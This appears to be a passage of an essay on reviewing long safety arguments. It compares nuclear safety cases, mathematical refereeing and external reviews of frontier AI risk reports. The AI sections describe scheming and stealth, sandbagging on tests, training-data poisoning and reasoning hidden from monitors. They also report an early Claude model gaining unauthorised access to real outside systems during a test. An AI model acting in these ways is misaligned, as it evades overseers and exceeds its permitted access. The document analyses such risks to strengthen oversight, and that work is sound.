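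The regulator also divides the work by subject. One report by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (2024) covers only external hazards to the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor, and only for the second step of the assessment. This lets specialists read what they understand, but somebody then has to check the assumptions that pass between subjects, and the whole airspace argument failed at this sort of boundary.

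Anyone commissioning a review of a long safety case should therefore expect the reviewers to check only a sample of it, even if they have years, and should ask how they chose that sample. A random sample suits a log of similar tests, such as the log of M's refusals. For the argument itself, it makes more sense to choose the claims that the conclusion depends on most.

### Does arguing for safety mislead the reviewer?

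Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem is with the safety case method itself, not just poor practice, because asking engineers to argue that a system is safe invites confirmation bias. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) is one of the main critical works on the subject. In a mailing-list thread headed *NYTimes* (2014), Andrew Rae summarised how the objection applies to regulators, who adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should be acting as adversaries.

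The Nimrod accident seems to support this. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* cites it as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it. It adds that the official report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave, the judge who examined the failure most closely, said that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" by giving people a false sense of security, but he also called them "invaluable" when properly used and recommended keeping them.

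Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety at Bielefeld University, doubts that the bias exists in the form Leveson describes. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (Ladkin, 2014) argues that assessors in civil aviation, which doesn't formally require safety cases, receive much the same documents as assessors elsewhere. Some companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems. If the documents caused confirmation bias, it should affect both groups. Ladkin had seen no such bias in the assessors they worked with, or in students who had learned to analyse arguments. Ladkin cited a study in which confirmation bias played no role in people's ability to detect logical fallacies.

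The comparison with aviation is a good argument against blaming the safety case format, but it doesn't show that assessors are unbiased, since both groups could be biased. Ladkin's impressions of students and colleagues are weak evidence, because a biased assessor would not look biased to someone who shared the same assumption. The study also covered only fallacies in the written argument. Confirmation bias would probably make it harder to notice what the argument omits, and a reader who is very good at spotting fallacies may still not ask whether the aircraft has a fire extinguisher in the right place.

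Ladkin thinks vague rules are a more serious source of bias. One international standard lets a company reuse old software if it has "adequate documentation" of past performance, and most people don't know what documentation would be adequate. Assessors then come under pressure to accept too little. The same could easily happen with frontier AI, where nobody has settled what counts as adequate evidence for most claims.

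*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reported an experiment on whether the notation people use for a safety argument influences its structure. Chris Hobbs, who worked on safety at the software company BlackBerry QNX, later cited the experiment in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019) as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, because the analyst sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. One experiment on people writing arguments can't establish how much the notation affects people reviewing them.

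Hobbs's 2019 paper is more useful for its account of what happened when QNX prepared a safety case as if arguing that its operating system was unsafe. The company had prepared six safety cases for the system between 2010 and 2016, and all of them had satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the engineers kept GSN but recorded every defeater they could think of, then tried to eliminate each one. They found more than 20 problems that everyone had missed before. Some took so long to fix that the company had to submit 13 formal requests to the certification body, each with a plan for correcting a problem.

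One of these problems concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automatic code check with every change. When earlier reviewers asked whether programmers followed the rule, they were told yes, and a random audit supported this. In 2018, reviewers asked whether anyone could think of a time when a programmer had not followed it. Some programmers said that people did not always repeat the check after revising a change. They had worried about this for some time but never had a good opportunity to mention it.

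This was not a controlled comparison, so the 2018 team may have found some of the problems simply because it was taking another look. The account also comes from the company that adopted the method. But the code check example is convincing, because the same programmers gave a different answer when the question changed. A reviewer could change the question in M's case too. Asking "Can you think of a way to reach M that isn't the app or theft?" would be more likely to bring up the training service than asking "Are these the only two ways?"

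Defenders of safety cases generally reply to Leveson that such challenges are already part of the method. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) points out that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose account of argument underlies the standard notations, treated assessing an argument as a way to strengthen it. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice it depends on somebody having the time and permission to attack the argument.

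### Putting a number on confidence

Weighing many pieces of evidence is hard, so researchers have proposed ways to calculate how confident a reader should be in the main claim. The reader scores each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the scores. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 of these methods. They tried to reproduce the inventors' example for each method, then looked for a similar case in which the method gave an implausible answer. They found such cases for nine of the 12. The inventors of only two methods had assessed them empirically, and most of the others offered just a worked example with a sensible result.

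Averaging confidence across parts of an argument can hide a fatal weakness in one of them. One of the 12 methods calculates confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in a proof that the software meets the specification. Suppose the two have equal weight, and a reviewer is certain of the proof but only 10% confident in the specification. The average is 55%. But a perfect proof that software meets the wrong specification gives no reason to trust the software, so a sensible answer would be close to 10%.

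Other formulas avoid this problem but depend on assumptions about how the evidence fits together. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, use one called Noisy-OR for independent pieces of evidence. With two pieces, it is

P = 1 − (1 − k)(1 − x₁v₁)(1 − x₂v₂)

Here each x is confidence in a piece of evidence, each v is how strongly that evidence would support the claim, and k is the confidence the claim deserves without any of this evidence. In their example, the evidence for an algorithm consists of test results (x = 90%, v = 17%) and a formal proof that nobody has checked yet (x = 50%, v = 100%). If k is zero, P is about 58%. The formula treats the tests and the proof as independent. If both rely on the same mistaken specification, they will fail together, and 58% is too high. The inputs are also guesses, and multiplying them doesn't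 make them more reliable.

Hobbs and colleagues accept that experts can't supply accurate scores, and use the numbers only to see which doubts would matter most. They built a railway safety case with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence, and recorded who had approved each document and when. Their program flagged that one approver, Jane Green, had passed a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. This is about ten pages an hour, twice the pace that the code review figures suggest. Green had approved almost all of the verification reports, and doubting Green's approvals cut confidence in the main claim by 67.68%. The decimal places are meaningless, but the result points to one person whose work somebody should check again.

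At present, the best use for such numbers seems to be helping a reviewer decide where to look next. "We are 95% confident in C0" should not count as a finding unless the reviewer can explain it without the formula. Graydon and Holloway's nine counterexamples don't prove that every method is worse than unaided judgement, but the burden of proof is on the people who propose a method, and a plausible example doesn't meet it.

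### How little anyone has tested

The evidence for the value of safety cases themselves is also poor, according to *Safety Cases*, a 2020 research review by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins. Buhl and colleagues found much the same. The main study of whether safety cases work relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and the reviewers described reports of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". All three reviewers work at York, where much of the method originated, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh. They dismissed the complaint that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they considered the risk of confirmation bias credible.

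They also pointed out that most other safety methods lack good evidence too, and that a lack of evidence doesn't mean safety cases fail. Companies rarely share their safety cases, and no manager will pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without.

Measuring how many flaws a reviewer catches should take much less effort. Greenwell and colleagues planned a trial in which students and engineers would mark the fallacious arguments in a set, some using the list of fallacies and some without it. Such a trial needs a few dozen short arguments with known flaws and enough people willing to read them. If the organisers also timed the readers, the trial would give both the review rate and the detection rate, which Greenwell's first study could not provide.

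## Refereeing a mathematical proof too long for one reader

Referees of mathematical proofs have several advantages over reviewers of safety cases. The whole argument is on the page, everyone agrees that a broken step leaves the theorem unproved, and the readers are usually experts on the exact topic. If referees struggle with an argument of a certain length, a safety reviewer is unlikely to do better. Mathematicians' attempts to check some extremely long proofs are well documented.

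### What referees do with a proof

A journal editor who receives a mathematical proof usually asks one expert, the referee, to report on it. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) is based on 95 interviews, mostly with journal editors, and about 100 referee reports. Editors rarely ask for a second report because checking a proof takes so much work. One editor estimated that perhaps five people in the world can follow all the details of some papers. Leading journals often ask a senior mathematician whether the result matters and a younger one whether the proof is correct.

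Editors disagree about how thorough the check should be. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a questionnaire to 27 editors and received 13 replies. Six editors thought a referee should check every proof in detail, though one of them admitted to being happy with a referee who checked some. Five thought checking some was enough. The editors, who choose the referees, estimated on average that 52.3% of referees did a good job of checking correctness. Nobody compared these estimates with the errors that referees actually caught, so the figure is not a detection rate.

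The editors allowed about 14 weeks for a 20-page paper but expected anywhere from 5 to 80 hours of checking. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said they spent eight to ten hours on average, though 50 was not unusual, and one had spent about six weeks doing nothing else. If a typical paper is 20 pages long, that average works out to two to two and a half pages an hour, half the pace of the two reviewers of M's safety case.

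Even that pace involves skipping. Geist and colleagues quote the mathematician Thomas Hales, who would have felt very fortunate to work through Frederick Almgren's 1,728-page proof in a year. Assuming 1,800 working hours in a year, that is a complete reading at about one page an hour.

To save time, referees look for the outline of the argument and study the steps they would not know how to do themselves, rather than reading line by line. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees opened a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing from earlier work on the problem where the difficulty must be. *Accepted proofs* (2023) also describes referees who pass over familiar kinds of argument and concentrate on details they have learned from experience to worry about. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it lets mistakes survive in passages that look routine. Another interviewee thought the first part of a 34-page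 paper was excellent and simply believed the second.

Referees also tend to check proofs by famous authors less closely. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians accept proofs, gives the example of Vladimir Voevodsky, who discovered years after publication that a key step in one of his own papers was wrong. Voevodsky concluded that nobody checks a trusted author's technical arguments in detail.

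An unknown author's proof may not be checked at all. Fukui, a psychiatrist, submitted a 60-page paper on a well-known problem about magic squares, and the journal returned it without a full review. The reviewer had not looked for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem nearly always contain one and that few number theorists would agree to search for it. Fukui later found that the paper lacked a proof of an essential step. The reviewer was right to doubt the paper, but based that doubt on earlier attempts at the problem rather than on the paper's argument.

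Referees more often find a step they cannot follow than a clear mistake. Mathematicians leave out routine steps by convention, much as writers of safety cases leave out warrants, so the referee has to ask whether the missing step is routine or the author overlooked a difficulty. Most authors can supply the missing reasoning, but a few have to withdraw the paper. Occasionally neither side can convince the other. One interviewee and a colleague spent several weeks on a paper and still did not believe the proof, but could not say what was wrong with it.

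Mathematical referees seem to agree more than referees in other fields. Geist and colleagues measured this with kappa, which is 0 when referees agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. A mathematics conference scored 0.78 and seven conferences in theoretical computer science scored between 0.20 and 0.56, compared with an average of 0.13 for four journals and conferences in neuroscience and information science. But these scores measure agreement on whether to accept a paper, and two referees can agree on that while missing the same error. Löwe later argued that agreement between referees cannot show whether mathematics is a special case.

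### Four proofs that tested the system

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than 350 years. The editors divided the manuscript among several referees. Two of them worked through the summer and emailed Wiles questions every day. Most were easy to answer, but one from Nick Katz exposed a fundamental flaw. Wiles and Richard Taylor needed about a year to repair it, and the finished proof appeared in 1995.

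Katz had already heard Wiles present the proof in a course of lectures and had not noticed the gap. Presumably a gap is easier to miss when the speaker keeps moving than when one has to vouch for every step. Katz's finding it as a referee is the best result of refereeing among the famous long proofs, but it took an outstanding expert, a whole summer and an author who replied daily, and few papers get any of these.

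Referees had less success with the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. In 1998 Hales announced a proof made up of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. According to Fukui, a panel of referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked for years and reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all the computations. The main paper came out in 2005 with that caveat. By then Hales had started a project to check the whole proof by computer, and the project finished in 2014.

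At one page an hour, a single expert could read the 250 pages in about six weeks. The real obstacle was the computation, because its three gigabytes of text would fill about a million printed pages, too many for anyone to check by reading. A referee would have to rerun the programs or write new ones, and then find a reason to trust them. A list of the parts that the panel had and had not checked would also be more informative than the figure of 99%.

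The classification of the finite simple groups is a theorem that claims to list every such group. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The proof consists of hundreds of articles by about 100 authors. It was too much for any panel to referee, and no referee ever read all of it. Specialists announced in 1983 that it was complete, but nobody had finished the proof for one type, the quasithin groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

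The classification was incomplete because none of the published articles covered one of the cases, and this would have been so even if every article were correct. A referee checking only one article cannot notice such a gap. It resembles the gap in M's safety case, which left out a third way to reach the model. Greiffenhagen cites historical research showing that specialists in these groups shared much of their knowledge in conversation rather than in print, so an outsider would have had trouble finding out which parts were missing.

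Referees reviewed Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, but most mathematicians have not accepted it. The conjecture concerns the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c where a + b = c. Mochizuki posted the claimed proof in 2012 as four papers, using a new theory that few others knew how to assess. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap at Corollary 3.12 and said that no small change could repair it. Mochizuki rejected their reading. His institute's journal published the papers in 2021. Mochizuki is the journal's chief editor, but a special committee made the decision without him.

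The critics narrowed the dispute to a single step, which is more than most arguments about safety achieve, but experts still did not agree. The proof had passed peer review, but as with M's safety case, it is more informative to ask who checked which steps and what they concluded.

### Why some long proofs get checked

Four famous cases suggest that length is not the main obstacle to checking a proof. Editors can divide a long text among several readers, as they did with Wiles's proof, provided that somebody also checks how the parts fit together. Extra readers help much less when a proof relies on a huge computation. These cases can't show exactly what makes a proof checkable, especially as all of them got far more attention than an ordinary paper.

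The number of people who know the area seems to matter more than the proof's length. Katz found the flaw in Wiles's proof within months, but six years passed before Scholze and Stix published their objection to Mochizuki's. Other number theorists understood Wiles's methods well enough to question them, while anyone assessing Mochizuki's papers first had to learn a new theory that might not work.

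An author who answers questions can save a referee weeks, but the answers have to let an independent expert reconstruct the step. Wiles could give such answers to every question but one. Mochizuki also replied to his critics, but his replies were not enough. A proof can be accepted without a journal. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to one. Several teams wrote long accounts that checked the argument and filled in details, and mathematicians accepted the proof because of their work.

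Greiffenhagen's interviewees consider use by other people the best test of a published proof, and those teams did something close to that. Mathematicians usually discover errors when they try to build on a result or prove it another way, and often it is the author who finds them. Mistakes in a paper that nobody uses may go unnoticed indefinitely, so the passage of time alone is no reason to trust it more.

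Several readers are also better than one because they may find different errors, just as the two reviewers marked different fallacies in the same aviation safety cases. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) argues that mathematicians are right to want several experts to check a proof before relying on it, because experts with different backgrounds check it in different ways. This benefit disappears if everyone skips the same passage because it looks routine. An editor who can find a second referee should probably choose one from a neighbouring field or ask them to start with the parts that the first referee accepted without checking.

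### Reading proofs written by AI

Editors were already complaining of too many papers and too few referees when Greiffenhagen interviewed them, and AI has since made papers much quicker to write. The preprint server arXiv, where most mathematicians post papers before publication, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced a new limit from 1 October on how often anyone may submit, and called it a stopgap. Submissions still rose to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

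These figures cover physics, computer science and other fields as well as mathematics, and arXiv's volunteer moderators do not referee papers. But the figures show that moderators have trouble keeping up with submissions even when they only check them lightly. Refereeing takes far longer, and a cap on submissions does not increase the number of experts.

AI systems have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with proofs that vary widely in length. In September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that smooth motion can break down in a finite time, which settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Two weeks later, mathematicians were still trying to understand the proof, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). At one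 page an hour, one person would need about four working weeks to read it all.

Bad writing made the paper harder to referee. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, complained that it does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. A referee needs to know this to decide where to read closely. Few mathematicians doubted the result, however, because the release described in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) included a computer-checkable version of the proof.

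The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, was far too long for one person to check. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude and released it in November as computer code with a four-page note. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it would fill about 60,000 pages if written out, which is 33 years of work at one page an hour. Others confirmed the proof within a day with proof-checking software, before anyone had written out the argument for human readers.

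Much of that length turned out to be unnecessary. Within five days, a rewrite made the code about 150 times shorter. If the written proof shrank in proportion, it would be about 400 pages, which an expert might read in ten weeks. This estimate is crude because code and prose may not shrink equally, but it suggests that asking for a shorter argument can save far more time than reading faster. Fukui describes an early human-readable guide of 265 pages, which depends on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Someone who read only the guide could therefore understand much of the strategy but couldn't vouch for the theorem.

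At the other extreme, Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that Claude's answer to the invariant subspace problem is only five pages long. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space leaves some smaller part of the space unchanged, and the proof gives a counterexample. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic read and confirmed the paper, and that journal review was still pending a few days after the paper's release on 2 December. A proof this short fits the ordinary refereeing system, although five dense pages can take longer to check than 20 easy ones. Nobody seems to have published how many hours the reading took.

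Readers sometimes have a second proof to compare with the first. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs, hours apart, that two classes of computational problem called VP and VNP are different. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that both proofs rule out any fast way to calculate a certain property of large tables of numbers. Specialists could compare how the two proofs handle the hardest step, which is more useful than comparing their conclusions.

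All of these proofs came with computer-checkable versions, so mathematicians have not had to rely on reading to decide whether the theorems are true. They read mostly to learn why they are true. De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible to people and give them insight. They accept that human proofs also contain gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. Their objection is a good reason to write better explanations, but not to doubt the theorem.

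### How a safety case differs from a proof

A proof contains its own evidence, so a referee who follows every step has reproduced the result. If the proof relies on another paper, the referee can read that too. Greiffenhagen's interviewees contrasted this with laboratory science, where a referee has to trust that the equipment worked as described. M's safety case is much closer to laboratory science, since even Katz could not have found the miscounted refusals by reading the test report.

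The computation in the Kepler proof is the nearest mathematical equivalent to the tests on M, since neither can be checked by reading. But anyone with the programs and enough computing power could have repeated the computation and expected the same answer. A reviewer repeating the tests on M would need access to the model, skilled testers and a reason to think they resemble future users. Fukui makes a similar point about medicine and the social sciences, where rerunning an analysis can't show whether a measurement captured what it was supposed to.

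Mathematicians also have a fixed standard, which requires each step to follow from what came before. They can disagree about whether a proof meets it, as they do over Corollary 3.12, but the standard does not depend on how useful the theorem is or how soon someone needs it. Two reviewers of M's safety case, by contrast, could agree on every fact and still disagree about C0 because one would tolerate more risk.

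The mathematical standard is stricter in another respect, because a proof with one broken step proves nothing until somebody repairs it, whereas a safety case can lose one of several independent pieces of evidence and remain fairly convincing. Reviewers of a safety case can therefore accept some flaws, but they have to judge how much each one matters, and a mathematical referee's training helps little with that.

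Mathematicians can also wait. Wiles took a year to repair the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the classification of the finite simple groups had a gap for 21 years after it was announced. A theorem can be true even when its first proof fails. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees withdrew a paper because of a serious mistake, but somebody else proved the result two years later, and nobody was hurt in the meantime. A decision about M's six-month release can't wait years while other people use the result.

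## Reviewing a safety case for a frontier AI model

Few outsiders have published a review of a safety case for a frontier AI model. A team of six examined an argument by Google DeepMind, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. None of these reviewers had close to the five years that the Office for Nuclear Regulation spent on one reactor design, and the developers kept building new models during the reviews.

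### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an argument that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The argument does not try to establish that the model's goals are good, which would be harder. It holds that even a misaligned model, meaning one with bad goals, would lack the necessary abilities. One is stealth, the ability to act without overseers noticing. The other is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. In outline:

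1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so this step passes Rushby's deductive test. The difficulty is in judging whether the premises are true and what their words mean. DeepMind supported the first premise with published literature and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests on tasks that stand in for real sabotage.

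Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe how six people reviewed this argument. Each gave about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total, which paid for a single round of comments. Their backgrounds covered safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The team worked through these steps:

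1. **Preparation.** Everyone studied safety cases, the CAE notation and Assurance 2.0.
2. **First reading.** Each member read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts.
3. **Scope and structure.** The team asked what decision the case supported, and checked its structure and logic.
4. **System model.** They drew up their own description of the system, because DeepMind had not published one.
5. **Risk pathways.** They brainstormed ways in which the model could cause severe harm and worked out four of them.
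6. **Evidence and theory.** In parallel, members followed up citations, looked for counterexamples and judged how strongly the test results supported the claims.
7. **Counter-cases.** They wrote three structured arguments for why the safety case was inadequate.

### Defeaters in the DeepMind case

The reviewers had trouble establishing what DeepMind was claiming. The paper's abstract called the model "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm, but the main claim in its diagram was that the model "could not" cause any. DeepMind did not define severe harm and had written elsewhere that society should set the threshold, so the reviewers set their own at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees, or whether "AI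 model" included the tools and memory attached to it.

The answers to these questions determine how much evidence is enough. A model that a few researchers use for experiments needs a weaker safety case than one that can change the code of Android or Gmail.

The most damaging objection concerns the first premise. DeepMind reasoned that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. The reviewers replied with two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

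CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital is weaker because the loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold. DeepMind could also reply that its premise concerns deliberate harm, which overseers are trying to catch. But a model could deliberately cause an outage by submitting a change that looked like an honest mistake, and it would need only enough stealth to seem careless.

DeepMind had labelled the evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but when the reviewers looked it up, they found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had worked in the past. To show that situational awareness is needed, DeepMind cited two papers as expert consensus, but the reviewers thought the papers supported a weaker claim. Anyone with DeepMind's published paper and a few days could have found both problems.

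On the second premise, the reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably succeed at DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that mattered, that it would lack the same abilities in real use. The tasks might not resemble real use closely enough, and DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Two reviewers tried to weigh the evidence formally by asking how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found that this helped their thinking, but they published no numbers because the inputs were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

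None of the listed steps involved rerunning the tests, although DeepMind had released them. The team therefore did three of the four checking jobs and trusted DeepMind's report of the results.

Some of the criticism may also be too harsh. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, but they held it to the standard for a deployment decision. If it was research, DeepMind was not obliged to supply hazard logs and risk targets. The reviewers called the case unusually explicit for the field, and they did not conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Their praise for Assurance 2.0 carries somewhat less weight because one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create it.

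### What the first reading found and what nobody pursued

The team's combined lists from the first reading already included many of the problems that it later developed further. By then the members could also see that the safety case was incomplete. Those with more experience of AI, model testing and safety assurance spotted more problems at this stage.

The remaining months therefore seem to have added little for the time they took. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. Instead they spent time building what DeepMind had not supplied, such as the system model and the risk pathways. The later work still had some value, because turning a suspicion about stealth into a counterexample that a developer has to answer takes research. But anyone commissioning a review should probably first pay several experienced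 people to read the document separately, pool their doubts and send it back if the gaps are large. Nobody counted the doubts on the early lists, so the study can't show what share of the final findings came from the first reading.

At the end, the team returned to those lists and found four significant points that nobody had developed during six weeks of structured work:

- The case covers whether the model is able to scheme, but not whether it is inclined to.
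- It treats this ability as all or nothing, though a model could have it in part.
- A model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- The paper presents an inability argument but relies on human oversight, which suggests a control argument, meaning one that safeguards would stop a model that tried to cause harm.

The last two are arguably as serious as anything the team did pursue, because the first premise assumes that oversight works. One counter-case, on human oversight, covers a related issue.

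The safety case also had a time limit. DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months, but did not specify any measurable change that would end its validity sooner. The reviewers pointed out that situational awareness and planning make a model more useful, so the developer would spend those months building the abilities that the argument relied on the model not having. Their review came out in April 2026, almost a year after the safety case. Even a team that started on the day of publication and worked at the same pace would have finished its first round with only one month of validity left.

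### The question that changed Anthropic's pilot report

METR had far more contact with the developer. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* was the company's first risk report of this kind, a practice run on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not fully negligible. By sabotage they meant misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. They also claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

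According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team received an unredacted draft of the risk report on 20 August. The team also received sample data from Anthropic's tests and a critical review by another group at the company, and could question staff in writing and on calls. METR published its review ten weeks later, on 28 October, but did not say how many hours the work took.

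METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on, and asked the company to confirm each one. Several concerned the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Monitors can check this text for signs of bad intent, but this works only if the text reflects what the model is doing. If a developer penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down. METR therefore wanted to know whether Anthropic had trained the model's reasoning to look acceptable.

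Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It later discussed the problem publicly in documentation for another model.

METR found this by identifying an assumption that the argument relied on and asking how far it was true, after which somebody with access to the records checked. A reviewer could not have found it by reading the draft, because the people answering for the company apparently did not know it themselves. Anthropic offered reassurance when asked to confirm an assumption, but investigated when asked "how much?" Similarly, programmers at QNX gave a more useful answer once reviewers stopped asking whether people followed the rule.

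The same issue came up a year later in the August 2026 report. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says the report disclosed that training had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

METR could not verify everything it heard. It wanted to check the company's checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but managed to interview only one. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR also had no way to confirm Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model.

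An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version lists 3 and 9. Some of the final issues were new, so Anthropic resolved more than 11 of the original 23. The final version also rates 16 of the report's claims separately. METR agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, which concerned hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. It thought that a simple bad motive might never need to appear in the model's written reasoning, especially after training pressure of the kind METR had uncovered. If so, both the monitors and the tests could miss it.

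METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It considered the evidence for the most important parts of the report rigorous enough, and it also cited Opus 4's limited abilities and reassuring experience with earlier models. Limited ability was one of Anthropic's own three claims, so METR's agreement rested mainly on Anthropic's argument, though much more on some parts than others.

### Right conclusion, inadequate argument

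METR relied more on evidence from outside the reports in its next two reviews. In March 2026 it published two reviews of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version it received in February and one of a revised version. It advised readers to use the first review. Reviewing the earlier version is good practice, because readers couldn't learn from a review of the final text alone how sound the argument was before the reviewers helped improve it.

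METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in tests because it could tell it was being tested, and Anthropic's assessment had missed some mildly misaligned behaviour. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

Those weeks without incident are reasonable evidence about the model, but not about the quality of the argument. They also came after release, so a reviewer who had to decide before then would have had only the weak claims to rely on.

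A lack of known incidents can also be misleading. In January 2026 an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside party's real systems during a cybersecurity test, because somebody had mistakenly connected the test to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company missed the relevant records in an earlier search and found them only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The incident happened in a test and not in public use, so it does not contradict what METR wrote in March. But METR was relying on the absence of this kind of incident, and this one went unnoticed for seven months. The developer again found it while preparing evidence for a reviewer.

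The May 2026 review was the most critical. It covered the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. The fear is that AI takes over research in some field and progress becomes dangerously fast. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe by this route was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the non-public material METR had, including answers to more than two dozen questions.

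METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of the evidence came from an internal survey about how people used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error similar to the miscounted refusals in M's safety case, but smaller. Finally, the argument did not account for the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research long before automating all of it.

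METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. A board told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not learn that the report's argument had failed.

### The 186-page report of August 2026

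Anthropic's next report covers models up to 15 July 2026, including Mythos 5 and an internal model that the company does not plan to release. Its 186 pages cover three threats: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

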